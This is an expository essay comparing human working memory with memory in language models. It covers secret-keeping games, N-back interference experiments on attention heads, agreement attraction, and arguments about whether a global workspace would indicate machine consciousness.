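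Most results so far suggest that language models don't have a human-like capacity limit. Baldelli and colleagues had a model host Hangman for four turns, then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fit the clues. A consistent model would confirm only the word it revealed. Four open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families did this in 2–12% of games when the researchers deleted their reasoning after each turn. Depending on the model, the failures included rejecting every word and accepting several.

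In the newest test, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games against ChatGPT Voice on 26 November 2026. They asked it to think of a five-digit number with no repeated digits and to score their guesses. If the number is 12345, the guess 12385 has four digits in the right place. ChatGPT said in every game that it had chosen a number, but its answers contradicted one another between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the researchers guessed that number, it replied that only two digits were in the right place. When they asked for its number at the end of each game, in four games it gave one that contradicted most of its answers, and in the other it said it had forgotten.

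These games don't separate memory errors from scoring errors, because an assistant that remembered its number but compared digits badly would also contradict itself. A control game with the number written in the chat would show how many of the errors come from scoring. Five games with one voice product are also weak evidence about the strongest text models.

Flawless play would not prove that a model had stored a number either. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that has no number and gives answers consistent with all its earlier ones. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average to beat it, the same as against a host with a real number. To show that a language model is holding a number, researchers would have to find the number in the model's internal states and show that altering it changes the model's answers.

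### Written reasoning as an external store

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can store a secret in it, as long as the system keeps the reasoning and hides it from the user. When Baldelli and colleagues kept the reasoning from turn to turn, the same four models were consistent in 82–98% of Hangman games, but the reasoning took up about ten times as much text as a short private note. A system that rewrote such a note after every turn was consistent in 76–100% of games.

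Storage wasn't always enough to keep a model consistent. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and answered questions about symptoms. One of the Qwen3 models was consistent in only 16% of these games with its reasoning kept, and in 18% with a rewritten note. Written reasoning also does not always help models select the right information. It raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 47% to 91% when the letters around the middle one were misleading, but it did not reliably improve card sorting. o1 lost track of the latest values even though it wrote out its reasoning.

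Like calculations a person writes on paper, a model's notes don't fade, and they can hold far more than four chunks. Whether they count as the model's own memory depends on what one includes in the model. The network has to read them back like any other text, but for the system as a whole they do what working memory does, holding information privately and making it available for the next step.

The companies that run these systems can also change what the systems keep. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, earlier Claude models lost their reasoning from previous turns, while newer ones keep it by default, and OpenAI lets developers choose. The same network could therefore fail to keep a secret number under one setting and succeed under another.

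## Why language models confuse remembered items

In a 2-back task with the letters R, T, K, R, a person has to compare the last R with the T. The first R is a lure, and someone who answers "match" because of it has remembered the letter but confused its position. People make most of their false alarms on lures, and so do many language models. The models can't have forgotten the T, because it is still in the context window. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* points out that a memory that stores everything perfectly can still fail if its contents interfere with one another during use. Psychologists have long suspected that interference causes errors in people too.

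### Decay, shared resources and interference

There are three main explanations for why people can hold so little in mind. The first is that memories decay within seconds unless people rehearse them or briefly turn attention back to them, so people can hold only as many items as they can refresh in time. The second is that all the items share a limited resource. In slot models, which are a version of this explanation, the resource comes in indivisible units. The third is that memories interfere with one another, without fading on their own or drawing on a shared resource.

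Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016), in *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, tested the three explanations against experiments on healthy people and rejected decay, at least for verbal material. The time it takes to rehearse a list doesn't affect memory once word complexity and similar factors are controlled for. This is a problem for the phonological loop, which relies on decay. Decay also explains memory for visual material poorly. If people refresh items at 50 milliseconds each, a rate that supporters of decay have proposed, and can keep up with only four, each item must be lost beyond recovery within 200 milliseconds. Any simple decision that occupied attention for longer would then wipe out the whole memory. People remember only two or three visual objects even when tested without delay.

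A shared resource fits more of the evidence, but not all of it. People remember a list of letters followed by digits better than an equally long list of letters, and two colours and two orientations better than four colours. If all items shared one supply, mixing kinds of material shouldn't help. Separate supplies for different kinds could explain the benefit, but remembering one kind can also impair memory for another, so a common supply would be needed as well.

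Oberauer and colleagues conclude that interference explains the findings best, though it has difficulties of its own. They distinguish three forms:

- In *confusion*, the cues for two items overlap, so a person retrieves the wrong one, much as a reader's eye can jump to the wrong line when the lines are close together.
- In *superposition*, the patterns for several items add together and distort one another, like words printed on top of each other. The overlapping keys in a fast-weight matrix have this effect.
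- In *overwriting*, two items share a feature and only one of them keeps it, as when a typesetter runs short of a letter and takes it from an older text.

Overwriting has the weakest support of the three. Fairly direct evidence for superposition comes from people who held two striped patterns in mind. When they reproduced the stripe spacing of one, their answers shifted towards the spacing of the other. This shift is hard to explain as retrieval of the wrong pattern, which would produce the other spacing instead of one in between.

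### Two explanations for the models' errors

Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, proposed that models fail because their attention is imprecise. In the example, attention from the last R should go to the T, but some goes to the neighbouring positions, one of which holds an R. Gong and Zhang trained 50 very small transformers for each N on the N-back task, each with one layer and one attention head. During training, attention became concentrated on the letter N places back, and the more attention that letter received, the more accurate the answers were.

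They measured the spread of attention by its entropy:

H = −(a_1 log a_1 + a_2 log a_2 + … )

Here a_1, a_2 and so on are the proportions of attention each position receives. Entropy is 0 if all the attention goes to one position, 0.69 if two positions share it equally and 1.39 if four do. As N rose from 1 to 3, entropy rose and accuracy fell. This is only a correlation, and most of Gong and Zhang's slightly larger networks were over 95% accurate on every version of the task. They also caution against comparing their networks directly with pretrained language models.

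Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, trace the problem to a later stage of processing. They found that a range of pretrained models did worse as the memory load rose, and that the errors were biased towards recent items. The models represented several items in overlapping patterns and succeeded only when they suppressed the irrelevant ones, rather than simply copying the item they needed from the context. Performance improved when the researchers suppressed information about the items' content.

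This second explanation is known as the interference account, but in Oberauer and colleagues' terms both explanations describe kinds of interference. Imprecise attention resembles what they call confusion, and overlapping contents resemble what they call superposition.

### Where attention goes when a model errs

Averages can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations, because attention could be on the correct item in most trials but miss it in exactly the trials where the model makes an error. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) therefore examined the errors of 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each model saw three solved examples and then a series of 24 letters, with the correct answer shown after each earlier letter.

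As in the earlier ChatGPT study, the score was d′. It compares the hit rate (the share of matches that a model reports) with the false-alarm rate (the share of non-matches that it wrongly reports as matches):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1, so 84% hits and 16% false alarms give a d′ of about 2. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a model that always answers "no match" in a series with 8 matches and 16 non-matches is right 67% of the time but has a d′ of 0.

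The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4. At N = 2, the median model wrongly reported a match for 79% of the lures next to the target position, but for only 4% of other non-matches.

Gong identified the attention heads that mattered most for each model's answers and checked where they attended on misses, the true matches that a model failed to report. In the median model, these heads attended more to a neighbouring item than to the target on only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. On the other misses, the error arose after the attention step. Sometimes the heads' output already favoured "no match", and sometimes it favoured "match" but later layers did not preserve that result.

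The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, was an exception to these medians. Its heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the five that Gong tracked may not be representative of the rest of the network. The evidence from attention is therefore weakest for the model closest to current ones.

Misses are also a lenient test of precision, because the heads seem to search for the current letter, which is at the target on a match trial. A head could therefore attend to the target without being able to find the position N places back. The heads favoured the target only about 25% of the time on non-matches that the models answered correctly.

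Lure errors, which most resemble human mistakes, show a different pattern. In 91–96% of them, a neighbouring position, usually the lure's, received more attention than the target. Gong argues that the model's mistake is to treat the lure as a match. A head searching for an R will naturally find the lure, so this pattern need not mean that attention is imprecise. To avoid the mistake, the model needs to register how far back the R was.

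The models' internal activations did differ between matches and lures. Gong trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to tell the two apart. In random pairs of one match and one lure, the median model's preference for answering "match" was stronger for the real match only 63% of the time at N = 2 (chance is 50%). The probe ranked the pairs correctly almost 100% of the time. Even when the models answered "match" to a lure, the probe classified it correctly in 95% of cases at N = 2 and 86% at N = 3.

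This result rules out missing information about the letter's position as the cause of the models' errors. It doesn't explain the errors by itself, because a probe can find information that a network never uses.

### Sharpening attention against removing distractors

To test for causes, Gong altered the models while they did the task. One change sharpened the attention of the three most important heads by dividing their scores by 0.67 before softmax. For example, if the target has a score of 2 and a neighbour has a score of 1, softmax gives them 73% and 27% of the attention before the change, and 82% and 18% after it.

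The other change weakened the distractors' content. Gong averaged the activations for each of the 20 letters to find the part of the activation pattern that distinguishes one letter from another, and then halved that part for every earlier item except the target, in every layer. The table gives the median effect of these changes and several controls:

| Change to the model | Change in d′ |
|---|---|
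| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Halve the letter information of all distractors | +0.60 |
| Halve a random part of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter information instead | −1.54 |
| Disable the ten most important heads | −0.93 |
| Disable ten random heads from the same layers | 0.00 |

Weakening the distractors helped in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and N tested. It worked mainly by preventing false alarms, whose median rate fell from 23% to 9% at N = 2 and 3, while the hit rate stayed just over 80%. Those rates correspond to a rise in d′ from about 1.6 to 2.3. The largest model had the biggest single gain. Its d′ rose from 1.60 to 3.38 at N = 3, which is better than its score at N = 2 without the weakening.

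Gong explains the difference between the two changes with a simple model of the decision. In slightly simplified notation:

d′ = (s − b) / √(D² + Z²)

Here s is the useful signal from comparing the current letter with the target, b is how far distractors push non-matches towards "match", D is the variation that distractors add to the decision, and Z is all other noise. If s = 2, b = 0.5, D = 1 and Z = 0.5, then d′ is about 1.3. Halving the distractors' content halves both b and D, which raises d′ to about 2.5. Sharpening three heads can remove only the distractor content that those heads let in, which is a small part of the total if other heads contribute too. The formula implies that removing all the distractor content should help more than halving it, but in the real models complete removal helped slightly less, with a median gain of 0.46. Gong acknowledges that the formula doesn't explain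 this.

The experiment is strong evidence that the distractors' content causes errors, but weaker evidence about the stage at which it does so. Halving a lure's letter information in every layer also changes the keys that attention compares with the query, so a head whose query is for an R becomes less likely to attend to the lure. Because the change spares only the target, it also makes the target stand out, which helps the model find it. Sharpening can't correct a head that attends mostly to the wrong item either, since it only increases the weight on that item. The results are therefore strong evidence against the explanation that attention is merely blurred, but they leave open how much of the error comes from selecting the wrong item and how much from misreading the right one.

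Gong also repeated Xiong and colleagues' narrower intervention, which removes a single direction from the activations. The median gain was 0.11, so both methods help, but the size of the effect depends greatly on how much they remove.

### Small transformers that do the task perfectly

A transformer's design does not make these errors inevitable. Xiong and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to do such tasks perfectly, and Gong trained two-layer networks that reached a d′ of 6.4 to 7.2 at every N from 1 to 6. The first layer can copy the letter from N places back to the current position, and the second can then compare the two letters without interference from the other letters.

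One layer of attention can't tell whether the current letter matches an earlier one. Suppose there are only two letters, A and B, and attention always goes to exactly the right two positions. The network's output is then a score f for the current letter plus a score g for the earlier one. The two possible matches give f(A) + g(A) and f(B) + g(B), and the two non-matches give f(A) + g(B) and f(B) + g(A). The matches add up to the same total as the non-matches, so no threshold can put both matches on one side and both non-matches on the other. When Gong fixed the attention of trained one-layer networks on the two relevant positions, d′ dropped to almost zero.

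Such a network can detect a match only if the letters themselves change where attention goes. This undermines the precision account even for the networks that inspired it. Across 300 one-layer networks, how sharply attention separated neighbouring positions predicted neither d′ nor the number of lure errors, and sharpening attention usually made performance worse. Gong still thinks softmax contributes to the networks' limit, because replacing it with certain other functions raised scores and flattened the decline.

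Pretrained models have many more layers than the task requires, so their errors must come from what they learned. They learned to predict ordinary text, which seldom requires ignoring a repeated letter because it is three places back instead of two. Finding an earlier occurrence of the same word is far more useful for that purpose, and an attention head that does this will tend to attend to lures, which are matching letters in the wrong position.

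The 15 models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026. The newest are from 2024, and all of them had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. By May 2026, leading models were nearly perfect on N-back tasks up to N = 3. They may have learned to suppress distractors, or they may solve the task in another way, and experiments on the older models can't show which.

### Retrieval errors in reading

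Researchers had already connected attention with human memory through a different kind of mistake. "The key to the cabinets were rusty" is ungrammatical because "key" is singular. Yet people read "were" faster in this sentence than in "The key to the cabinet were rusty", as if the plural "cabinets" made it more acceptable. This effect is called *agreement attraction*.

Wagers, Lau and Phillips (2009), in *Agreement attraction in comprehension*, argued from seven experiments that readers store the number of the subject correctly but make mistakes when they retrieve it. They attributed these mistakes to *cue-based retrieval*, in which readers match cues from each word against everything in memory at once. In "the key to the cabinets were", the cues from "were" are for a noun that is both a subject and plural. "Key" matches the subject cue and "cabinets" matches the plural cue, so readers sometimes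 retrieve "cabinets" and overlook the ungrammatical verb.

Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, noticed that attention has the same structure as cue-based retrieval. The query acts as the cues, the keys describe the stored items, and the attention scores measure how well they match. They tested GPT-2 using *surprisal*, which is higher the lower the probability the model gives a word (a probability of one in eight is 3 bits). When a verb was ungrammatical, a distractor that agreed with it lowered its surprisal, consistent with people reading such verbs faster. Attention in a head specialised for grammar was also consistent with interference.

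Even the smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. If each one performs a retrieval, the model makes 144 retrievals per word, whereas people make only one or two according to theories of human reading. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (Timkey and Linzen, 2023) therefore introduces a recurrent network with a single attention head and compares it with an experiment in which people judged whether a verb could follow an opening such as "The drawer with the handle". People were more willing to accept "cuts" after "The drawer with the knife", because a knife can cut even though a drawer can't. They were also more willing to accept the plural "open" after "The drawer with the handles".

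The network's attention shifted towards the distracting noun in both cases, and the two effects added together when a noun fitted the verb in both ways, as they did in people. But when neither noun fitted the verb, people correctly rejected it 75–90% of the time, while the subject received only 53–56% of the network's attention to the two nouns. Distractors that fitted the verb grammatically also affected the network's attention more than those that fitted it in meaning, a difference not seen in people. In GPT-2, one head responded only to grammatical fit and another only to fit in meaning, so human-like behaviour in the whole model can come from heads that are not individually human-like.

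The kind of information the network retrieves may matter, as well as how often it does so. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) compared three language models and found that the one whose attention operates on grammatical structures rather than individual words best captured human sentence processing.

The resemblance also depends on the type of sentence. Titus von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested 11 transformers with up to 4 billion parameters. For sentences like the one about the cabinets, all 11 showed attraction where people do. In sentences such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", people show the same effect, but the models disagreed with one another and none reproduced the full human pattern. Von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that the models may have learned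 agreement errors from people's mistakes in their training text. A model could then reproduce the result of a human memory failure without having one itself. Copying is a less likely explanation for errors on N-back lures, which can't be common in ordinary text.

### From similar interference to the same mechanism

Xiong and colleagues cautiously conclude that people and language models may face the same challenge of selecting relevant information despite interference. This is reasonable, since almost any system that holds several similar items and needs only one of them would face that challenge, but it doesn't follow that people and models meet it in the same way. Gong goes a little further, saying that the mechanism in the models resembles interference accounts of human working memory. But those accounts include confusion between items, which is very similar to the precision account that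 Gong rejects for the models.

A decline with rising N also does not identify a mechanism, because networks with very different memories can produce it. Gong trained several other kinds of network on the task and found a decline in a fast-weight network (linear attention) and in one related to Mamba, though a large LSTM solved every version. People could show the same decline with yet another kind of memory.

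If the mechanism were the same in people and models, whatever increases or reduces interference in people should do the same in models. The evidence so far is unfavourable. Chattaraj and Raj suggest superposition as a cause of errors in models too, but the models they tested reversed the usual human pattern of interference between old and new information. Model size also accounted for about half of the variation in how well models recalled first values, but only 6% for the latest ones, so a single kind of overlap is unlikely to explain both. People have an advantage with mixed lists, so researchers could also alternate letters with digits in the N-back task and test whether people and models benefit equally.

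Even with a close match, there would still be no human experiment like Gong's. A person who falls for a lure may have retrieved the wrong letter or misused the right one, and as Gong notes, behaviour alone can't show which. The closest evidence comes from recordings in monkeys, in which Xie and colleagues linked overlapping neural patterns to confusions between neighbouring positions in a sequence, but they did not change the overlap to see whether the errors changed too. Electrical stimulation has disrupted one memory while sparing another, which is closer to removing the target than to removing distractors. To match Gong's experiment, researchers would have to weaken the neural patterns for the distractors, leave the target's pattern intact, and show that lure errors become rarer.

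## Whether having a working memory is evidence of consciousness

Some philosophers and scientists think that a working memory, or something closely related to it, would be evidence that a machine is conscious. "Conscious" has two main senses here. A mental state is *access conscious* if a person can use it in reasoning, speech and action, and *phenomenally conscious* if being in it feels like something. Someone adding 79 and 86 has access to the carried 1, because they can add it, say it aloud or write it down. A machine could plainly have this kind of access, so the dispute is about whether it would also feel anything.

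The argument has three premises:

1. Information is conscious when it is in a *global workspace*, a central store that takes in information from many specialised parts of the mind and makes it available to all of them.
2. Working memory is this workspace, or contains it.
3. Some artificial systems have a workspace, or engineers could easily add one.

These systems therefore meet a condition for consciousness. They are conscious if having a workspace is sufficient, but if it is only necessary, they may not meet the other conditions.

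### The global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed a version that describes the brain. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) explain in *A Case for AI Consciousness* that, in this theory, specialised *modules*, such as those for vision or movement, process information unconsciously and in parallel. The modules' results compete for entry into the workspace, which can hold only a little at a time. The workspace then sends the winning information back to the modules, a step called *broadcast*. In Dehaene's version, information enters through *ignition*, in which one pattern of activity suddenly takes over the workspace and suppresses its rivals.

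Binocular rivalry illustrates the competition. When each eye sees a different picture, people experience first one and then the other. This fits a workspace with limited room, but it doesn't show that being in the workspace is what makes a picture conscious. Two other kinds of theory don't tie consciousness to working memory. Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious when the person is suitably aware of being in it, and integrated information theory requires a certain level of integration (Persuh, LaRock and Berger, 2018, *Working Memory and Consciousness*).

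According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew 14 indicators of consciousness from five groups of theories rather than relying on one theory. They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one that had the indicators. In their 2025 article, they set out the method more formally and argue that it can also cover theories on which consciousness is more than computation. On this approach, having a workspace makes a system a better candidate for consciousness but does not settle whether it is conscious.

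The second premise has support from Alan Baddeley, who thought of the episodic buffer in his model as a global workspace. But Persuh and colleagues note that Baars himself did not think everything in working memory had to be conscious. If the workspace is only one part of working memory, a machine could have the other parts without the workspace.

### Remembering what one did not see

If people can keep something in working memory without being conscious of it, a working memory is not enough for consciousness. Soto, Mäntylä and Silvanto (2011) reported such a case in *Working memory without consciousness*. They briefly showed participants a striped patch, followed by a mask to keep them from seeing it consciously. Several seconds later, participants compared its tilt with that of a second patch. Participants did better than chance even when they gave the first patch the lowest visibility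 rating.

*A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* (Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues, 2017) reported a much larger effect. A square flashed in one of 20 places, again followed by a mask. After 2.5 to 4 seconds, 17 people reported its location and rated its visibility from 1 (not seen) to 4 (clearly seen). They chose the exact location on 69.1% of the trials in which they said they had seen the square and on 22.4% of those in which they said they had not, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. A visible distractor during the delay made no clear difference.

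In a second experiment, people also had to remember one or five digits. Their accuracy for unseen squares was 25.6%. They remembered the locations of unseen squares less precisely with five digits than with one, but remembered those of seen squares equally well. Memory for unseen squares was therefore not entirely separate from ordinary working memory.

One objection is that people sometimes saw the square but rated it "unseen". If such trials were as accurate as other seen trials and the rest were guesses, about 27% of the "unseen" trials would have to be mislabelled to produce a score of 22.4%. That is too many to be occasional slips, but people who are reluctant to say they saw something faint could mislabel that many. Another objection is that people guessed the location immediately and then consciously remembered the guess.

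To test both explanations, mislabelling and an early guess, Trübutschek and colleagues used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. When people had seen the square, their alpha and beta rhythms weakened throughout the delay. There was no appreciable sign of this weakening on unseen trials, even when the answer was within two places of the right one. About half of the unseen trials were this accurate, so if mislabelling explained the result, up to half of these near-correct trials would really have been seen, and the weakening should have been partly visible. The researchers also couldn't tell from the recordings which location people would choose until it was time to respond, which counts against an early guess.

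The researchers propose that the unseen location was kept in activity-silent storage. They simulated this with the facilitation model of Mongillo and colleagues. When the mask was near a critical strength, the network reactivated the location during the delay on 50.8% of trials and did not on the rest. Recall of the location was better than chance in both cases.

Persuh and colleagues are not convinced, mainly because the evidence that people were unaware still comes from their own ratings. For example, a hidden square might slightly change how bright the mask looks, so a person could consciously notice where the mask looked odd and truthfully deny seeing a square. They recommend measuring awareness with a forced choice instead. They also object that people only had to store the location, whereas working memory makes information available for manipulation.

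In a follow-up experiment on manipulation, *Probing the limits of activity-silent non-conscious working memory*, Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues asked people to mentally rotate the remembered location of a square and report the result. People did better than chance even for unseen squares. But when they performed the rotation, their alpha and beta rhythms weakened as they had for seen squares, and the researchers could read their guess from the brain recordings. The researchers concluded that silent storage supports only passive short-term memory, and that people must bring its contents back to consciousness before they can manipulate them.

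This conclusion depends on what the weakened rhythms mean. If they are a sign of consciousness, people probably became aware of a guess about the location without having seen the square. If they are a sign of active processing, conscious or not, the rotation may have been unconscious. But in that case, the absence of weakened rhythms in the earlier experiment doesn't show that the stored location was unconscious.

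The newest experiment adds conflicting evidence about how the brain stores unseen items. In *Tracking the Unconscious*, Gambarota, Luria and colleagues (2026) tested memory for tilted stripes over a delay of about a second. When 24 people said they had not seen the tilt, they still answered correctly about 56% of the time (chance was 50%). An EEG signal that usually accompanies visual working memory was stronger before correct answers than before wrong ones, which suggests active storage. The researchers suggest that this could be an early phase that gives way to silent storage.

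However, only 14 people provided enough data for the EEG analysis, and their accuracy was not reliably above chance. A similar signal appeared when there was a mask but no target, so it may not have reflected the stripes. The lowest rating meant "I did not see the orientation", so people could have chosen it after consciously seeing a patch.

The case for unconscious storage is therefore fairly good but unproven, and the case for unconscious processing is weaker. The difference matters for machines because a context window or a fast-weight matrix mainly stores information. If people can store a location without being conscious of it, a machine's ability to store one is poor evidence of consciousness.

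### Whether a network's memory is a workspace

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini list the four conditions that Butlin and colleagues take from global workspace theory. First, a system needs several modules that can work in parallel. Second, it needs a workspace of limited capacity, with attention selecting what enters. Third, the workspace must make its contents available to all the modules. Fourth, the selection must depend on the system's current state, so that the system can consult one module after another during a complex task.

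A transformer's context window does not meet the condition that items must compete to enter, because every word gets a key and a value. The stored items do compete later, when softmax divides attention among them, but those that receive little attention remain stored. The context window also lacks broadcast, because each layer has its own keys and values, which other layers cannot read directly.

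A fast-weight matrix comes closer to being a workspace, since its fixed size limits what it can store and, in Gated DeltaNet, the network controls how strongly each input enters. But each matrix also belongs to one layer, and only that layer reads it, so the rest of the system lacks the direct access that a workspace requires.

The best candidate for a global workspace inside a transformer may be the vector of activations that passes from layer to layer, because every layer reads it and adds to it. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so early layers can use later layers' results only after the model writes them down. Written reasoning is therefore the closest thing a language model has to broadcast. It also passes through a limited-capacity channel, one word at a time, although all the earlier words remain available.

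Some philosophers think it is a mistake to require that a global workspace have limited capacity. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) notes that standard language models don't seem to have a global workspace, but suggests that a high-capacity machine may not need a limited workspace. The brain has to select information to avoid overloading its systems, whereas a machine might send large amounts to all its parts.

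Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if a person's working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand, the person would still be conscious, and of vastly more. This is persuasive about the person, who keeps all the other features of a human mind, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that never had a limit, because the machine may lack those features.

If they are right, a machine that could hold only about four items would be no better a candidate for consciousness than one that could hold thousands. But they still require information to compete for entry through a bottleneck, even into a workspace with a large capacity. A context window isn't a workspace in this sense, because all of the input enters it without competing.

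### Building a workspace around a language model

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main claim is about *language agents*, programs that use a language model to make plans and act on them. Their example is a group of simulated characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023. For each character, the program stores observations, beliefs and plans as sentences in one long file. When the character has to act, the program retrieves the most recent, important and relevant sentences and gives them to the language model.

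They don't think these characters count as conscious under the workspace theory, because the file holds everything together without clearly separate modules, and sentences don't have to compete to enter it. They propose splitting the file into modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans, all connected to a central workspace. At regular intervals, a function would choose 50 candidates for the workspace, made up of the 10 most striking perceptions and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. The workspace would combine these into coherent plans and send the results back to the belief and planning modules.

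For readers who think a workspace must have limited capacity, they add a rule that keeps only the 50 best items from the new candidates and the current contents. None of this requires a new language model. They conclude that the agent would be phenomenally conscious if global workspace theory is correct, and that it would be easy to build with existing technology.

That result could equally count against the theory. If the theory implies that a few rules for sorting sentences can make an unconscious program conscious, some people will doubt that it gives a sufficient condition for consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a sharper version of this worry, the *small model objection*. Two sensory neurons could feed a two-neuron "workspace", which could send signals back to them and to a fifth neuron that moves a robot's arm. This network would nearly meet their conditions, and a few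 more neurons might be enough to meet them fully, but hardly anyone would call it conscious.

They reply that most functional theories face this problem, and that critics should say what else consciousness requires. If it requires the ability to think, act as an agent or have a point of view, they believe a language agent could meet that requirement, while the tiny network probably could not. This makes language agents better candidates for consciousness than the tiny network, but in arguing this way they concede that a workspace may not be sufficient by itself.

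Another objection is that the evidence for the theory comes from people, who are already conscious. Experiments such as those on binocular rivalry compare conscious with unconscious information in people. They may show why a person is conscious of some information and not of other information, without showing what a machine would need to be conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that any theory developed without machines in mind faces the same difficulty, which is true but doesn't resolve it.

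Experiments on machines can test part of the theory. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes an artificial agent with a workspace whose capacity researchers can reduce. The experiment tests whether reducing it weakens ignition and broadcast and makes the agent worse at multi-step tasks. A positive result would show that the workspace gives the agent access to information, but it could not show that the agent feels anything, because all the measurements concern access.

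### Whether the right function is enough

The argument assumes *computational functionalism*, the view that the right kind of computation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever carries it out. *Biological naturalism*, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, holds instead that consciousness requires an organic, living substrate. If so, a program could match human working memory in every computation, with the same capacity, errors and broadcast, and still not be conscious. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* considers biological naturalism as an alternative to functionalism. It adds that even if functionalism allows conscious AI in principle, we may be unable to judge whether a particular system is conscious.

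Functionalists reply that the most promising explanations of consciousness refer to broad functions of the brain, such as using gates to select information for wider distribution. Conventional computers seem able to perform these functions, so anyone who thinks living tissue is also necessary should explain what it adds. This reply is stronger against someone who accepts the workspace explanation and merely adds a requirement for living cells than against someone who thinks the theory explains only access, because on the second view something else must explain experience, and that could be biological.

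Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention an intermediate position, *neurofunctionalism*, which says that consciousness depends on function but that the relevant functions are so detailed that only brains can perform them. On this view, it could matter whether a network stores information by the same mechanism as the brain. A fast-weight matrix that reproduced the effects of calcium in real synapses might be more relevant than a list of 50 sentences, even if the list performed more of the functions of a workspace.
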